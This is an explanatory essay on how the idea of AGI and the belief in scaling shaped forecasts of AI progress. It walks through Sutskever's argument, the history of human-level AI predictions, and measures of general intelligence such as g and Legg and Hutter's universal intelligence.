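# How the idea of general intelligence and the belief in scaling shaped expectations of AI progress

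## The argument that two ideas set the expectations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with the breadth of human ability. Companies, researchers and forecasters have predicted many different dates for its arrival. Much of the recent confidence about those dates comes from a second idea, the belief that language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) will get better at everything at once if they are made larger and trained on more text.

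In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever argued that these two ideas had given people the wrong expectations of AI progress. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" had shaped everyone's thinking. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. Together, he said, the two terms "overshot the target".

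He made the case in a few minutes of talk and didn't number the steps, but it comes apart into four premises:

1. The term AGI arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", and it named a system that can already do everything.
2. Pre-training seemed to deliver such a system, because more of it made a model better at everything, more or less uniformly.
3. A human being is not an AGI in that sense.
4. People have a foundation of skills, and beyond it they rely on continual learning: they acquire lasting new knowledge and skills over time without losing the old ones.

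Narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task. Sutskever's example is the chess program that could beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, but could do nothing else. People who found this unsatisfying asked for the opposite, general intelligence. According to Sutskever, the term became popular more because of this complaint about game-playing programs than because of any careful account of what a finished intelligence would be like.

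Sutskever's claim that a human being is not an AGI holds only if "can do everything" means being able to do it now, without further training. In that sense a surgeon can operate, but a school-leaver can't, even though she could train as a surgeon. No one alive could do every job today. A reader who has always used AGI for a system that could *learn* any job will reply that people obviously qualify, and will not see what there was to overshoot.

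Pre-training then seemed to provide the generality that the word described. Developers did not have to decide which skills to teach, because they always used all the data. Sutskever told Patel that companies liked this because it was a low-risk way to spend money. A firm that buys more computing power and data knows it will get a better model, whereas a firm that has its researchers look for a new idea may get nothing. He had similarly said earlier in the conversation that the single word "scaling", which refers to making models and their training runs bigger, was enough for a whole industry to know what to do next.

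Sutskever contrasted language models with a fifteen-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model and knows far less. But he said the teenager knows what they do know more deeply and would not make the mistakes that models make. He offered this as an observation and cited no measurement.

Sutskever concluded from the four premises that the first very capable system will be something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who doesn't know very much yet. Its owners would send it to work as a programmer or a doctor, and it would need a period of trial and error to become good at each job. Patel described this as the difference between a finished mind that knows how to do every job and a mind that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed. If Sutskever is right, the date when someone builds such a system will be earlier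 than the date when it has mastered the work.

Sutskever's conclusion does not quite follow from his premises. People become competent by learning on the job, but a machine might become competent in another way. A single model can take in more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so it could in principle have the knowledge of a surgeon, a programmer and a lawyer before it starts work. To rule this out, Sutskever must also assume that pre-training will continue to leave a gap that only learning in use can fill. He does believe this, and told Patel that the fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", by which he meant that what they learn in one setting carries over poorly to others.

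He co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the current wave of neural-network research, and GPT-3, the language model that persuaded many people to believe in scaling. He is therefore a good witness to what researchers in the leading laboratories believed, but no better placed than other experts to say whether the belief was wrong. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, since his company had by then raised $3 billion on the promise of a different technical approach. But he held this view before the company existed. In an earlier conversation with Patel, while still at OpenAI, he said that the existing approach would go "really, really far" but was quite likely not the exact form that AGI would take.

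He still expects AI to match human abilities. Asked when a system that learns as well as a human might exist, he answered five to twenty years. In a speech at the University of Toronto, which TechRadar's *Quote of the day* describes, he said that AI will one day do all the things people can do. He also did not claim that scaling had stopped working. He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that he "walks back" his remarks in a post three days after the interview came out, but the post made a similar point: scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, though "something important" would still be missing.

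Others in the field think the missing piece is smaller than he does. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems.

### How a language model is made

Sutskever's argument depends on the difference between what a model learns before its release and what it learns afterwards. That difference comes from how developers build models.

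A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The parameters start out random. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the network produces useful output, and in this sense a model learns only when its parameters change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software, where programmers write the instructions by hand. A neural network picks up whatever patterns help with its training task, without anyone writing in the rules of grammar or chess.

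In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that piece slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. No one has to label the correct answers, because the text already contains them. The text also includes recipes, legal judgments, proofs and computer code, so a model that predicts it well has to learn something about cooking, law, mathematics and programming. One simple training task can therefore produce a broad range of abilities, which is why people associate pre-training with generality.

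Developers score a model's predictions by the *loss*, and lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the piece of text that came next, the loss on that piece is −ln(p), and developers average this over a large amount of text. A model that gave the right piece a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3. At 50% the loss is about 0.7, and at 100% it is zero.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation all this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. People also use the word loosely for the chips that do the calculating. Compute grows with the size of the model and the amount of text, and it is expensive. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

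A model fresh from pre-training continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. So developers fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a score for the result determines how its parameters change. In one form of RL, the score comes from people's judgments of the model's answers. In another, the model works on something like a mathematics or programming problem, perhaps for thousands of steps, and a grader marks its solution. In the simple version that Sutskever described to Patel, the training program uses that one mark to adjust every step, so the model learns nothing from a long task until the attempt is over.

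RL requires developers to choose tasks, a decision that pre-training had let them avoid. Sutskever thinks this is already undoing some of the impression that pre-training left on people. A model that Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, announced in November 2026 illustrates the choices involved. The company credited the 594-billion-parameter model's gains to more efficient pre-training and one large RL run, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The RL included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The company said this made the model stronger at coding, and that it had not fully optimised the model for conversation.

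A model's parameters normally stay the same after release. If a user tells a chatbot that it has made a mistake, the correction does not alter the model, as Transformer explains. A document that the user pastes in becomes part of the model's current input, and the model can draw on it (researchers call this in-context learning) until the conversation ends. Some products save notes and feed them back in later, which helps but does not change the parameters. A doctor learns from ten years of practice, but a model that has held a million conversations has the same parameters it had at release, unless its developers train it again.

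To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks let researchers compare models with one another and across years, and most claims about the speed of AI progress are based on them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Sutskever suspects that developers unintentionally widen this gap by choosing RL tasks that resemble the tests they want a new model to do well on.

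### The parts of a forecast

A forecast of when AI will reach some level needs a target, a measure of how far today's systems are from it, and a rate at which they are closing the distance. In the simplest case the arithmetic is one line:

years remaining = (target − present level) ÷ progress per year

Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster lists 100 tasks that make up an office job and decides that doing 90 of them will count as doing the job. The best system does 40, and the number has been rising by 10 a year, so the remaining 50 will take five years and the forecast is 2031. If the target were all 100 tasks, the forecast would be 2032. If the target stayed at 90 but a task counted only when nobody had to check the result, the system might do just 20, and the same rate would give 2033. If the original target and measure stayed but progress slowed to 5 tasks a year, the forecast would be 2036.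 These changes move the date by up to five years, though only the last might reflect new information about what the system can do.

Real forecasts are often looser. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that if you "eyeball the rate" at which capabilities are increasing, it looks as though we will get there by 2026 or 2027. That forecast rests entirely on the rate, but the sentence doesn't specify what "there" is or how capabilities are measured. Sutskever's forecast of five to twenty years has a clearer target, a system that learns as well as a human, but he gave no measure or rate, so a listener can't recompute the range when a new model comes out.

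People can also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Someone who thinks of AGI as Sutskever's eager learner would want to know how well the model does after six months in an unfamiliar job.

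The two ideas that Sutskever picked out supply different parts of a forecast. "AGI" supplies the target. The belief that pre-training improves everything together makes it easy to choose a measure and estimate the rate of progress, because if all abilities improve together, a forecaster can track any convenient number (loss, a benchmark average, even training compute) and extend its past trend. Without that belief, the forecaster has to track abilities separately, and the date depends on the slowest one that the target requires. If the target is a system that learns well, the forecaster needs to measure how quickly it improves at something new, rather than how well it scores on what it can already do.

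The evidence for each premise comes up in turn below, starting with how researchers came to want a general intelligence at all.

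## How general intelligence became the goal of AI research

Researchers wanted a machine with the full range of human ability for nearly fifty years before anyone called it artificial general intelligence, and they repeatedly predicted when they would have one. Sutskever's first premise, that the term arose as a reaction to narrow AI, applies only to the end of this history.

### Turing's forecast

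The British mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest forecast that people still cite. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

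Turing expected computer storage to grow about 6,000-fold, from the roughly 165,000 binary digits of the Manchester computer he used as an example to about a billion. He thought the programming would be harder. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate would need about fifty years to write a billion, provided they discarded none of their work.

By 2000, ordinary desktop computers had the storage Turing predicted, a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), but no program could yet play the game to his standard. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that language models pass the test. If their result holds, Turing's date was about 25 years too early. *AGI*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, cites their paper when discussing how hard it is to tell machine text from human text. Turing may have wanted to persuade as much as to predict.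 Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper quotes his friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing meant it less as philosophy than as propaganda.

Turing had already noticed the contrast between narrow and general machines. People think of machines as inflexible, he wrote, because each one they have seen "is designed for a very limited purpose". He attributed much of this to small storage, and he pointed out that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and the right program it can do any computation that another machine can. But somebody still has to write the program for each task. Writing all these programs by hand would be slow, so Turing suggested writing one that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Sutskever's eager fifteen-year-old, described 75 years later, is a similar idea.

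### The General Problem Solver

The field got its name at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where some researchers lobbied for "complex information processing" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who attended, had worked with the programmer J. C. Shaw to write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. They then looked for a single method that would work on every kind of problem. Newell and Simon (1958) described the result, the General Problem Solver, in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. The program set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*.

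Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program had descriptions of the present state and the goal, and a table showing which differences each operation removed. It found the most important difference between the two and looked up an operation that removed it. If something prevented that operation, removing the obstacle became a subgoal, and the program applied the same method to it.

One puzzle has three pegs and two discs. Both discs start on the left peg, with the small one on top, and the goal is to move both to the right peg. A player moves one top disc at a time and may never put the large disc on the small one.

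1. The program compares the start with the goal. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg, and the table gives the operation "move the large disc to the right peg".
2. The small disc is in the way, so moving it becomes a subgoal.
3. On the right peg the small disc would still block the large one, so the program moves it to the middle peg.
4. The program moves the large disc to the right peg.
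5. It compares again. Only the small disc is still out of place, and the program moves it to the right peg.

The program was general in the sense that its method was not specific to discs. With a different table, the same program could work on algebra or logic.

But for each new kind of problem, a person had to write the table and specify the possible states, what every operation did and which differences mattered most. George Ernst and Newell reported in a 1969 book that the program could handle eleven kinds of task, including disc puzzles, integration in calculus and proofs in logic. A person can write down the complete rules for all of these in advance. Simon and Newell knew that most problems are not like this, and called such problems "ill-structured". Their example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. No one can list every operation on such a policy, or say how far a draft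 is from a good one.

They expected the new methods to extend to these problems too. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Simon recalled that Newell increasingly focused on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept their early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. Newell was still working towards that theory in the last decade of his life with a system named Soar.

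Wang (1960) proved more theorems than the Logic Theorist had by giving up on generality. The Logic Theorist had found proofs for 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and had mostly run out of time or memory on the rest. Wang's program handled only one branch of logic, using a fixed procedure that always determines whether a statement in that branch is a theorem. It proved all of the theorems in the book's first five chapters, more than 200 in total, but the procedure could not have been used to solve a disc puzzle. Wang's faster computer explains some of the difference in speed between the two programs.

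### Predictions of human-level machines

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk to a meeting of operations researchers, and Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages from it. Simon described one program that discovered proofs, another that played a fair game of checkers and a third that designed small electric motors, as well as a computer that composed counterpoint. He warned that successful examples were "still very few". He then made four predictions for the next ten years and added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

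Over the next thirteen years, Simon, the statistician I. J. Good, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky each predicted when machines would match or exceed people at everything.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Missed; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which a person had posed |
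| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | No agreed way to decide |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about them (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1965 | 1985 | Missed |
| An ultraintelligent machine exists, more probably than not (Good) | 1965 | 2000 | Missed |
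| A machine has the general intelligence of an average person (Minsky) | 1970 | 1973–78 | Missed |

Minsky's prediction comes from a *Life* magazine article that he later said misquoted him. Some of his contemporaries were more careful. Fortune (1958) suggested that a computer might "someday" prove a brand-new theorem, but gave no date.

None of these forecasters had a way to measure how far the machines of their time were from the target. Simon had a handful of programs that each did one impressive thing, and he inferred that programs would soon do everything. But if each new task takes a specialist years of work, programs can gain new abilities for decades and still be far from doing everything.

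Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, also gave a reason to expect that machines would not stay at the human level for long. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), has four steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
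3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Whether step 4 follows depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the one before. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last. Then the total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, however many redesigns there are. But if the problems get harder as fast as the machines get better, every redesign takes two years, and progress is steady, with no explosion. Good didn't show which of these to expect. His argument also doesn't need the general intelligence he assumed, because a machine that was superhuman at designing machines and poor at everything else could start the process.

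### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the turn to narrow systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and later in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He observed that AI projects often succeeded quickly at first and then slowed down. Researchers treated the early success as a first step towards solving the full problem, but he said that by that standard, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon. He thought researchers wrongly assumed that human skill consists of facts and rules that a programmer can write down. In his view, people mostly rely on a sense of what matters in a situation. A programmer who tries to replace that sense with rules needs further rules about when each rule applies, and then more rules for those.

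Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day. His argument is weaker against systems that learn from examples, since no one has to write their knowledge down as rules. He also underrated what computers could do without human-like understanding, and in 1967 he lost a chess game to the program Mac Hack.

The applied mathematician James Lighthill reached a similarly gloomy conclusion in his 1973 review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He emphasised the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. If a program has 10 options at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 10^20 sequences of twenty. A method that solves a small puzzle in a second can therefore be useless on a realistic problem, even on a much faster computer. After his report, the British government cut its support for AI research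 at most universities.

Researchers then had more success with narrower goals. To build an *expert system*, programmers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. With MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, a doctor answered questions about a patient's symptoms and test results, and the program applied its rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blind comparison, outside specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease doctors. XCON, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, chose the components for customers' orders and saved the company millions of dollars a year. However, MYCIN could not help a doctor treat a broken leg, and to extend it, programmers had to interview more specialists and write more rules.

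Deep Blue was narrow in a different way. It had special-purpose chips that examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and chess masters had helped its programmers adjust how it scored them. Simon and Newell had chosen chess for their 1957 prediction because playing it well seemed to take general intelligence. Deep Blue fulfilled the prediction thirty years late, but it was no closer to handling unrelated tasks, such as applying a sick-leave policy. Researchers who still wanted broad intelligence then needed a way to distinguish their goal from successes like this one.

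### Where the terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper presented at a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. Gubrud argued that tiny self-copying factories and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race, and he needed a name for AI that could run a war economy without people. He defined the term as AI that is at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and could take a person's place in almost any industrial or military work that calls for intelligence. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. The AI did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

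The term spread from a different source. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. Springer published the book under that title, and an annual series of AGI conferences began in 2008. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the term.

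The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same goal, though philosophers also used the term for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the term because the opposite of strong is weak, and Deep Blue was not weak at chess. Kurzweil avoided this problem by contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", and "narrow" then became the usual opposite of "general".

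Goertzel and his colleagues were working at a low point for the field. He told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI became popular among researchers who thought that projects such as Deep Blue had distracted the field from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone outside the AGI group was wasting their time, even though some of the narrow work later helped the whole field.

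Sutskever is largely right about why the term caught on. His account fits Goertzel and Legg, and Mitchell gives the same explanation, also using a chess program as an example. Sutskever's account doesn't fit Gubrud, who was worried about what would happen once machines could replace soldiers and factory workers and did not present AGI as a response to game-playing programs.

Sutskever also said that the term named a system that can already do everything. The record on this is mixed. Gubrud's machine could do any job, but his definition includes acquiring knowledge, so it may have had to learn the job first. He pointed out that an owner could then copy it without another "20-year educational process", which is impossible with human workers. Goertzel warned that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", since every system will be better at some problems than at others. Simon's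 1965 prediction of machines that could do any work a man can do matches Sutskever's description most closely, but it came more than thirty years before the term. Anyone who expected a system that could already do everything could have got the idea from the field's founders without hearing of AGI.

### How past predictions compare

By 2018 people had made about 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to a count by the research project AI Impacts cited in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The best-known study of such predictions, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year someone had given 50% likelihood, or the median for a group of experts. When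 a prediction concerned AI slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

The predicted years were often fifty years apart, even among people the study classed as experts. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about the field. They rejected the first, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. They found more support for the second, that AI is always about twenty years away. 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 others put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed had put it a similar range of years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over anyone else and that current predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

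The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the study's spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. The study had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so a researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Kurzweil and Good were among those who appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong recalculated the figures with people grouped by field.

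| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The predictions still cluster, though less strongly. More than a third of all predictions fall in a fifteen-year window, but the groups differ widely, and Armstrong himself called the data "incredibly sparse".

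AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler fault in the comparison with failed predictions. If equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, every year for thirty years, then by the end most of the ten-year predictions would have failed, but hardly any of the thirty-year ones would have had time to. The failed predictions would be mostly short ones, even though nobody's habits had changed. So if the failed predictions in the database look just like the whole set, people's habits probably did change. AI Impacts also made a fairer, direct comparison and found that people predicted AI similarly far ahead before and after 2000. This still counts somewhat against the forecasters, because people who keep giving the same number of years as decades pass may not be using much information about what has happened in between.

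The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than the rest. All of them put AI less than thirty years away, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the others. But the people who made these public predictions may not have been typical. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the early 1970s, the median answer was fifty years. That figure is rough, because his questionnaire seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty. Still, it suggests that many less prominent researchers didn't share Simon's expectations.

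The same pattern appears in later decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the database with 65 predictions, shows that surveys tend to give dates about ten years later than public statements by similar people. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people who worked on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Optimists may have been more likely to join the AGI community, so the gap doesn't show that the idea of AGI made anyone more optimistic. But a member of the public who listened mainly to people working on AGI would have heard a date about eighteen years earlier than other AI researchers were giving.

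## Treating intelligence as a single quantity

Extrapolating from a single score is safe only if the abilities that matter improve together, and an average can hide differences in how fast they improve. Suppose an AI system scores 50 out of 100 at translation and gains 10 points a year, while at bookkeeping it scores 30 and gains 2. Its average is 40 and rises by 6 a year, so a forecaster who tracks the average will correctly expect it to reach 70 in five years. By then the system will score 100 at translation but only 40 at bookkeeping, and its bookkeeping score will take another fifteen years to reach 70.

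Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the assumption plainly in *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he chiefly meant data and the compute for training and running the model. On this formula, every tenfold increase in resources brings the same gain in intelligence, so raising spending from $1 million to $10 million would add as much intelligence as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion.

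Altman added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a fixed budget bought ten times the resources each year, then by his formula intelligence would rise by the same amount every year, and a forecaster could draw a straight line to any target. But Altman gave no unit of intelligence and no test for it. Anyone checking the formula has to choose a test, and the line might be steep for translation but almost flat for bookkeeping.

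The idea that intelligence is one quantity is much older than language models. Psychologists had evidence for it in people by 1904. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, later helped write a mathematical definition that also covers machines.

### The common factor in people's test scores

The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Statisticians call this a positive correlation. They measure correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Scores on tests of reasoning, language, spatial thinking and many other mental abilities all correlate positively. Spearman attributed this pattern to a general factor, which he called *g*.

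Factor analysis is the method for extracting such a factor. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and mental rotation at 0.63, and arithmetic and mental rotation at 0.56. The analyst looks for a hidden score for each person and a "loading" for each test, which measures how strongly the test is linked to the hidden score. If the hidden score is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for rotation fit, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that is associated with the hidden score. That share is 81% for vocabulary but only 49% for rotation.

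An analyst can usually find loadings that fit three positively correlated tests, so the fit is weak evidence for a single factor. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor may not fit them. For large sets of tests, psychologists generally need narrower factors too. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a popular compromise that puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy and more specialised abilities below it. On this view, someone might have a high *g* and also be unusually musical.

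The hidden score summarises differences between people. It may or may not correspond to one thing in each person's head, and psychologists have proposed at least two other explanations for the same correlations.

Scores on different mental tests may correlate because the tests draw on overlapping processes. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear when no general ability exists. If the mind had 100 small, independent processes and each test used a random 50 of them, two tests would share about 25, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. Every pair of tests would correlate, and factor analysis would find a general factor, *g*. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is a modern version, in which most tests draw on a few processes for controlling attention, along with others specific to the kind of test.

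Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006 for why mental abilities are correlated, in which the abilities start out independent and then strengthen one another. A child with a good vocabulary learns more from reading, and the facts she learns make the next book easier. By adulthood her abilities have risen together without a common cause.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to be better at swimming and sit-ups, so tests of athletic ability would produce a physical *g*. But no single organ provides fitness, which depends on the lungs, heart, muscles and much else. Chollet also points out that fitness only helps in some environments, since even a very fit person can't survive on the surface of Venus.

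The three explanations for the positive correlations imply different forecasts. If one mechanism drives all abilities, improving it improves them all. If tests share some processes, improving a process helps only with the tasks that use it. If abilities reinforce one another, gains spread over time, and only in a learner that keeps learning from what it does. All three explanations predict the positive correlations, so the correlations can't show which one is right.

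Even if a single mechanism explained general intelligence in people, machines would not necessarily have one. We can infer a lot from a person's skill at chess because she must have used more general abilities to learn the game. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the skill directly, so its play doesn't support the same inference. Legg and Hutter similarly note that a program made of separate tricks for IQ questions might get a respectable score and be "next to useless" at anything else. Researchers have since found common factors in AI benchmark scores, but these describe differences between systems, just as the common factor in human test scores describes differences between people.

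### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to a person, a fly or a chatbot. They condensed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into an equation.

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent and the coin-tossing system is the environment. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

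The equation is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, written as a rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each action, from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, written as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay a total reward above 1.
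- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

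Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. When an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 next. Most of us would call 10 the intelligent answer because adding two is much simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

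A toy world with two environments, an alternation game and chess, shows how the sum works. In the alternation game, the agent gets a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. Suppose the shortest programs for the game and chess take 2 and 5 bits, respectively (real ones would be much longer).

| Environment | Weight | Expected reward, chess specialist | Expected reward, simple learner |
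|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation game, K = 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chess, K = 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.031 | 0.225 |

The learner can't play chess at all, but it scores about seven times as high as the specialist. Legg and Hutter likewise rate Deep Blue low, because it would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

Nobody can calculate the exact sum, because finding K requires knowing that no shorter program describes the environment, and no general method can tell whether a shorter candidate will eventually produce the right answer or run forever. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test from a measure that is "only asymptotically computable".

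The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For any two machines, the difference in length is at most a fixed number of bits, because one can run a program that imitates the other, but each extra bit halves the weight. If chess took 2 bits to describe on a different machine and the alternation game took 5, the specialist would score 0.25 and the learner 0.028, reversing their order.

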